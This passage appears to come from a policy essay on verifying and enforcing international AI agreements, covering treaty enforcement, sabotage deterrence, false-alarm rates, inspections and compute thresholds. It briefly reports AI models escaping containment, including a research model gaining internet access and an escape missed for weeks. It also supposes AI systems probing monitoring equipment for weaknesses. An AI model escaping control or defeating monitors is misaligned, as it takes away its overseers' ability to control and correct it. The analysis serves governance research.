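The harm was additive, so a slow response was tolerable. The unexpected emissions averaged between 17,000 and 63,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2019. Each further year at that rate would have postponed recovery by another three to ten weeks. That delay mattered, but it was small enough to give scientists time to check their findings and governments time to act on them.

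The violation may not be entirely over. Foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will leak for years, and nobody knows how much of it there is. The Montreal Protocol Scientific Assessment Panel's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that researchers had traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to a source region but could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped. The treaty works despite this uncertainty, and the assessment still projects that average ozone outside the polar regions will return to 1980 levels by around 2040.

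The two cases also differ in who was cheating. The Russian government built the 9M729 itself, so complaining to Moscow meant complaining to the violator. The Chinese government could close illegal factories without giving up anything it considered vital. Under an AI treaty, exposing a company that had evaded its own government might likewise get quick results, while exposing a government's own project might achieve much less.

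### From sanctions to sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines to avoid years of argument. Scher and colleagues give an Executive Council the power to rule on disputes within hours or days, using procedures they adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council finds a violation, it can reprimand the state, require it to surrender AI hardware, or recommend that other members take "Protective Actions". The drafters hope that members would wait for a ruling before acting if it came quickly, though they accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A member can complain to the council that another has misused Protective Actions.

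Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project or destroying its infrastructure. A researcher at MIRI imagines the treaty's members telling other countries to accept monitoring or risk an attack on their data centres, even if it might provoke military retaliation. He calls the general approach "verification at gunpoint". It would shorten the time needed to confirm a violation, because a state that couldn't prove its innocence would already be at risk of attack. He argues that leaders would go this far if they believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Leaders who thought the chance was one in a hundred might hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a suspicious building.

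Knowing how much time they had would also help members. The MIRI researcher discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to the number of chips a covert project might have, to show what a covert project could achieve. He has mixed feelings about the idea because members would be doing the research they had banned in response to a project that might not exist.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, attack data centres with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

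MAIM relies on denial, which stops an action from succeeding, whereas sanctions punish a state for having acted. Denial suits AI better in one respect, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals may not fear later punishment but still has no reason to pay for a project that will fail.

But rivals can't sabotage a project they don't know about. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may need early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. It also favours agreements that define which AI capabilities are a concern. Without a definition, each state would have to judge for itself when a rival's large training run had become a bid for dominance, and could easily be wrong.

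Sabotage also has to destroy progress, not just interrupt it. Suppose a secret project needs ten months of work, and its rivals take six months to find it. If their attack causes three months of repairs but leaves the project's results intact, the project moves to a new site and finishes after 13 months, before they find it again. If each attack destroys all six months of work, the project never finishes. Model weights and algorithms are easy to copy, so a team that expected sabotage would keep copies elsewhere.

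### Destroying data centres under Plan A

Because either government may cheat, Plan A would put each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. According to Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips would stop working unless they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other would withhold the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. According to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, the purpose is to make progress reversible, since the computing power built after the deal would be lost if the deal ended.

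In his Forethought critique, Davidson doubts that the threat would work, first because governments might not detect a breach in time. A delay of several days might be too long, because the violator could finish an intelligence explosion or copy its new models and algorithms to a safe place before losing its data centres. It would then have a head start in the race to rebuild. It might also have millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse this kind of work, but admits that defenders need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

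His second doubt is that the attack might fail, because a violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres. A third major power would complicate enforcement. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach only of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

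Davidson worries most about whether the wronged party would choose to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would strike back. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation protects the violator. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. China might prefer to keep its data centres and join the race.

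Destruction would also weaken China's position in that race. By 2040 under Plan A, China would have 20% of the world's AI compute and the United States 35%. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If both lost everything else, the United States would have about ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much. This larger relative lead makes an American threat against China more credible, though the American economy would still suffer enormously.

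The losses would extend well beyond data centres, because a violator that still had chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly. These would have to be destroyed too, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries.

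A government could still rationally carry out the threat if it feared the race enough. Suppose it considers the loss of its AI industry a fifth as bad as a global catastrophe. It should then destroy both sides' data centres only if this would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. A president who thought a race was 50% likely to end in catastrophe might do it, but a successor who put the risk at 10% would not. Plan A has to last through several changes of leader, and a violator could wait for a leader who seemed unlikely to act.

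### Faster responses in 2026

Governments and companies have stopped AI systems much faster than the United States responded to the 9M729. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounted that October. Anthropic had launched one new model, Claude Fable 5, for general use only three days earlier. It restored both withdrawn models on 1 July.

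According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so they cover only the last stage of a response. California alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the July escape for weeks. If a company takes two weeks to notice a problem, a 35-second shutdown is about 0.003% of the total delay, and a faster switch would make no practical difference. The system is valuable once monitors can raise the alarm within minutes and someone on duty has the authority to act.

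Rival states could not easily match either response, even with the same technology, because they might have to persuade a suspicious foreign government to hand over records, search for a hidden facility or risk a war. OpenAI owns the records that show what its models did. Its managers can order a halt without a vote, and the staff who run the computers work for them. The Commerce Department had legal authority over an American company that was selling its models openly and could be expected to obey.

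Companies and states also have different incentives. A company has its own reasons to stop a model that might damage its systems or reputation, and it can resume work a few days later if the alarm was false. A state that halts its own projects because of a rival's complaint may fall behind that rival. If it ignores the complaint, the rival must either accept the risk or use force.

A treaty could copy some of the conditions that let companies act fast. States could agree in advance which records inspectors may see, who can order a halt, and how long it may last. MIRI's Executive Council is an attempt at this, but it can't cut the power in a country that refuses to admit the council's officials. Plan A comes closer, because the rival state already controls the messages that keep the chips running.

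### Automatic responses and false alarms

Davidson suggests that, as the amount of compute grows, governments could avoid hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. A violator could then no longer hope for a timid president or a long debate, and the response might begin within seconds.

The system would also have to judge the evidence within seconds. American officials took six years to get from the first signs of a missile violation to a public finding, in a case where the separate tests looked legal. A forbidden training run could similarly look like a permitted one. Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if real violations are rare. Somebody might also trigger the system on purpose, for example by feeding its sensors false data to start a conflict between two rivals.

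People can make the same mistake slowly. Ifft recalls "Curveball", an informant whose false claims about Iraqi weapons helped make the case for the 2003 invasion. He adds that inspectors took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though the missiles are large and the inspectors had unlimited access. A state under MIRI's "verification at gunpoint" could face a similar demand to prove that it had no hidden chips.

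Nuclear strategists faced this choice during the Cold War. According to a passage on missile warnings reproduced by the blog Isegoria, forces able to react within 15 minutes may deter an attack, but pose "an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos can survive an attack, so their owner doesn't have to fire before it is sure the warning is real. Money spent on protecting missiles therefore gives the owner time to think, which faster launch procedures do not.

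For AI, a temporary halt could provide some of that time. When monitors detected something suspicious, Plan A's "continue" messages could stop automatically for a day while inspectors visited the site. Leaders would still decide whether to bomb it. A false alarm would then lead to a lost day of computing instead of a war. If the data centre kept drawing full power after the messages stopped, the other side would also have much stronger evidence of a breach than the first warning provided.

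The halt would have to apply to both sides, or each would be tempted to raise false alarms to slow the other down. It would not stop chips hidden before the deal, which could run without the messages. A small hidden project may need years to become dangerous, so governments could spend weeks confirming what they had found before using force. They would have to act faster if a monitored data centre ignored a halt.

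## What zero tolerance costs and where to apply it

Halting a data centre for a day over a false alarm does limited damage, but a regime that tries to catch every violator will have many false alarms. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 sites, five of which are breaking a ban, and the test catches 99% of violators but wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will probably flag all five violators, along with about 100 innocent sites, so only about one alarm in 21 will be real.

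If acting on an alarm means sending an inspector, about 105 visits are a small burden for finding five violators. If it means cutting off the power or bombing the building, the authorities would do this to 20 innocent sites for every guilty one. Making the test more or less sensitive doesn't remove the problem. The table compares the original test with both versions.

| Violators caught | Innocent sites flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
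|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

An official who will lose her job over one missed violator has a reason to choose the top row, while one who has to answer for every wrongful raid would prefer the bottom row, which lets a violator escape.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a law-abiding country has 300 sites, the middle test has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of them. For a country with the same 300 sites and one secret site, the chance of at least one flag is 99.95%. A treaty that imposed sanctions after any alarm would punish the law-abiding country almost as often as the violator, so a country would gain little by obeying it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that complies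 may be punished anyway.

Strict zero tolerance requires a response to every violation, but an alarm is only evidence that one occurred. Inspectors could run a second, equally accurate test on the 105 flagged sites. Nearly all the violators would fail again, along with about one innocent site, so five in six of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two tests produce errors for different reasons. If both rely on detecting steady, heavy power use, they might both flag the same innocent smelter.

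*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a series of responses to unclear evidence. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and then use methods more intrusive than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases they could demand that some or all of a country's AI clusters shut down while they investigate. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty when the evidence is ambiguous, so that a state couldn't build up a significant violation from several doubtful ones.

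Monitoring chips continuously would require a far lower error rate than testing each site once. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that recorded the electric current drawn by one AI chip running a small model. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate could be dozens of times lower, since a single alarm is weak evidence, but the data centre would still have hundreds an hour. For the whole data centre to have only one a day, each chip would have to average about 270 years between false alarms.

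Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, since a large training run would use that many. That would filter out random errors, but it wouldn't prevent false alarms when a new but permitted program looked strange on every chip.

### When inspection reveals too much

More thorough inspections would settle many false alarms, but they also expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive, without revealing so much else that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states can't reach a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

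Suppose deterring a violation takes at least a 60% chance of detecting it, and the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give at most a 70% chance. Any level between the two would work. If the rival state insists on 90%, they can't reach a deal, so demanding near-certainty can leave the rival with no inspections at all.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why inspections failed in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and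 this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The INF Treaty gave inspectors narrower access, and X-ray equipment at the Votkinsk factory let them identify banned missiles without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

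Secrecy may explain fewer failures than these cases suggest, because governments sometimes demand inspections to prevent an agreement. SIPRI cites the chief American negotiator at the first SALT talks, who wrote that President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

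AI data centres hold several kinds of secret, so an inspector with full access might copy model weights, read military files or learn which power line to cut. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that governments reduce this risk by keeping AI facilities away from military equipment.

### Inspection and distrust

Inspection can also make the parties trust each other less. SIPRI describes an experiment in which students supervised two workers but could watch only one of them closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the supervisors later had to choose which worker to watch, nearly all chose the one they had already been watching. They knew the other worker would work hard without close supervision, but they couldn't tell whether the watched worker would have done the same.

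In a hostile atmosphere, even a check that finds nothing wrong can raise suspicion. In the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles on a large scale, and took this as a sign that it was about to. SIPRI adds that people tolerate airport searches because they accept the searchers' authority or have no choice. Rival states do not accept one another's authority.

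The study appeared before the INF Treaty, under which inspectors watched the two sides destroy their missiles while relations improved. Inspection clearly doesn't always damage relations. But the Soviet leadership had already become more willing to accept inspectors, which fits SIPRI's view that politics affects verification more than the reverse. An AI treaty that began with unlimited inspections between hostile governments would have a harder start.

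### Checks that keep secrets

Computers could carry out some inspections without showing anyone the secrets. In one design that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware in a data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if someone changed the data. The owner later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Machines there confirm that the data matches the string, run the agreed tests and report the result. The rival might learn only "yes" or "no" about a model that could take up terabytes.

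In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about data centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Some of the technology already exists. Certain AI chips support confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program ran. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions don't yet cover work spread over several chips. They suit small checks better than frontier training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips.

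Another approach is to record the traffic in and out of a cluster with a separate device that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for such a device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that states could get around on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress.

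If these tools worked, they would considerably ease the conflict between transparency and security, but only at data centres that a state had declared, because they can't find hidden ones. The inspectors who install and guard the equipment would also still learn where the data centre is and how it gets its power.

### Punishing people who report themselves

Punishing every lapse harshly gives people a reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose a company discovers that its model escaped from a test. The fine for an escape is $50 million, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding out on their own. Reporting the escape would cost the company $50 million, while staying silent would cost it $10 million on average. The company will report only if the fine for a reported escape is below $10 million, or if it has other reasons to be honest.

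Since 1976 American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the Federal Aviation Administration discovers a violation by other means, it generally waives the fine or licence suspension for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

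Denmark passed a law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase shows how much the controllers had left unreported, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

California's SB 53 gives companies less reassurance because it doesn't promise leniency to a company that reports its own mistake, though it exempts incident reports from public records requests and protects employees who report serious dangers. The report could even be evidence that the company violated the law by departing from its safety framework. A company may also avoid learning about its mistakes if it expects to be punished for them. Anthropic found three of its 2026 incidents by reviewing its own records, and it would have had less reason to look if each discovery had brought a large fine.

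Leniency can also lower the expected penalty for deliberate violations, as Admati and colleagues warned, because a company can plan to confess. Aviation regulators address this by protecting only inadvertent violations, but an AI regulator might struggle to tell an accident from a risk that managers knowingly took.

Employees can report violations that their employers would rather hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that staff on large AI projects should regularly visit a building that the other side has secured. If every visit is the same length, the employer can't tell who reported something. Paying rewards only for claims that inspectors can confirm would discourage false accusations. A state could still defeat the scheme by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little.

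### Surveillance and concentrated power

The number of people a regime has to watch depends on which violations it is meant to eliminate. Tracking the most advanced chips affects mainly the companies that make and own them, while rules about research affect many more people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking that training on monitored clusters uses only algorithms that are already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Authorities would also log and review the training data. Software could do much of the reviewing, so fewer people would see private code, but the government would still decide which ideas researchers may try.

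Suppose a government screens 20,000 researchers each year for forbidden work, and ten of them are doing it. A test that wrongly flags 1% would put about 200 innocent people under suspicion every year. Some would lose their jobs or their freedom to travel while officials investigated. Other researchers might avoid legal work that resembled the forbidden kind. To prevent violations that needed only an ordinary computer and an idea, the government would also have to monitor private conversations, which comes close to Bostrom's "freedom tag".

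Such a system would also give a lot of power to whoever ran it. Officials who could read every company's code and shut down any data centre could favour an ally, steal an algorithm or silence a critic. They could also secretly run the only uninspected project.

Verification data has been misused within a democracy before. SIPRI recounts that Henry Kissinger gained almost complete control of information about the first SALT talks and often withheld it from the secretaries of state and defence. A former member of his staff said the White House had expected him to falsify estimates of how many submarines the Soviets could build. If one office controls the evidence, the public and even other ministers may be unable to tell a real violation from an invented one.

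*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes to limit these dangers by monitoring only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards leave small projects unmonitored and delay enforcement. If compute needs fell so far that small projects could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to choose between monitoring far more people and accepting that some violators would go undetected. Supporters of strict control can argue that a catastrophe would reduce liberty more than surveillance would. That argument is strongest when the danger is well established and the surveillance would work, but Ćirković's worry about radicalisation is a reason to doubt that it would work.

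### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators can respond to every violation without treating them all harshly. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion and advice, and most cases end there. If a company doesn't cooperate, they move up to warnings, fines and criminal charges, and finally to withdrawing its licence. They move back down when it cooperates. The threat of severe penalties gives companies a reason to listen early on, and because few cases reach the top, the regulator has the resources to pursue them.

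Some of the best evidence comes from Australian nursing homes, which Toni Makkai and Braithwaite studied in the 1990s. Compliance improved after visits from inspectors who made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect. It fell after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers and from those who were simply tolerant. This supports a firm but respectful manner more directly than it supports the full pyramid. Nursing homes expect the inspectors to return, as companies do in Harrington's model. The failure of HOPE in its second trial shows that a consistent, measured response doesn't always change behaviour.

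The pyramid suits late safety reports and incomplete risk assessments, where a first offence does little damage, but not the publication of a catastrophically dangerous model, where regulators have to prevent the first offence.

### Strict control of a few inputs

Zero tolerance produces fewer false alarms when it applies to few sites. If inspectors tested 20 chip factories and packaging plants with the 99% test, they would expect one false alarm every five rounds. They could investigate each alarm thoroughly, and a missing shipment of chips would be easier to confirm than a suspicious computation.

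Harack and colleagues favour agreements about what goes into AI, such as chips, over agreements about how people use the finished systems. They compare this to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks. A rule about inputs is less likely to become outdated than a list of forbidden uses, since nobody knows how powerful future AI will be.

Model weights are another candidate for strict control, but only if their theft or release could do irreversible harm. A government could require a company to investigate every unexplained transfer of such weights, while letting it correct a late report without a penalty. Few companies hold weights that dangerous, so the surveillance would be narrow. Those companies would still need to avoid punishing honest mistakes, or staff might hide a near miss that revealed a security weakness.

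Controls on inputs also restrict harmless uses. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The loss to ordinary life would have been enormous. Similarly, the chips that train a dangerous model can also help to design medicines, so banning their production would do much more harm than requiring every new chip to go to a registered site.

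Strict control of new chips doesn't deal with chips that have already disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus more on stopping misuse at monitored sites than on tracking where new chips go or finding hidden ones.

### Safety margins

A treaty can allow for some undetected cheating by setting its limit well below the point of danger, so that

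limit + largest undetected excess < danger point

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and a treaty limits training runs to 10^26. A developer trains a model up to the limit and then continues on 10,000 hidden H100s, which inspectors find after 90 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the hidden chips add about 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, about an eighth of what a dangerous model requires, so the treaty has still prevented one despite the violation.

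The margin shrinks as training methods improve. The next table shows how long each limit would keep the cheat below the danger point if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, the central estimate used earlier for algorithmic progress. The rows include the proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list, at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and the columns are the two ends of their range for hidden sites.

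| Limit on a training run | With 10,000 hidden H100s | With 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 years | 1 year |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 years | 1 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | No margin | No margin |

With 100,000 hidden chips, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 gains only about three months, because most of the computing happens on the hidden chips. Finding them in 45 days instead of 90 would gain another seven months at the lower limit. A stricter rule for honest developers is therefore a poor substitute for a better search. The lower limit would also ban every run between 10^24 and 10^27, all of which would be safe today if the danger point were right.

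In return, the authorities can be lenient about small breaches. A developer that exceeds a limit of 10^24 by 10% is still far below the danger point, so a modest fine may be enough. Penalties should rise steeply for larger runs, so that a developer already over the limit still has a reason not to go further. But if the danger point is uncertain by a factor of ten, the margin may be much smaller than it looks, and the authorities should tighten the limit before the evidence becomes clear.

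### Staying just below the line

Any system of tiers gives people a reason to stay just below the next tier. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and unusually many firms have 49. An AI developer could likewise train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid SB 53, or divide a large cluster into several that each fall below a treaty's limit.

Stopping below a limit is harmless if the limit includes a safety margin. A developer that obeys a cap of 10^26 FLOP when the danger begins at 10^27 has served the rule's purpose, whatever its motive. Stopping short is a more serious problem when supervision starts at the limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require licences from 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. A developer just below the ban would already be under supervision, and to avoid supervision it would have to use less than a hundredth of the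 compute allowed under the ban.

To make it harder for developers to stay under a compute threshold by splitting up their work, regulators can add together all the compute that contributes to one model, as SB 53 does with later fine-tuning, and all the clusters one owner controls. They can also inspect a random sample of projects below the threshold. These measures won't stop people who secretly pool clusters under different names, or a developer who finds a method that makes a small run dangerous. Regulators would also need to test some models for dangerous abilities regardless of how much compute went into them.
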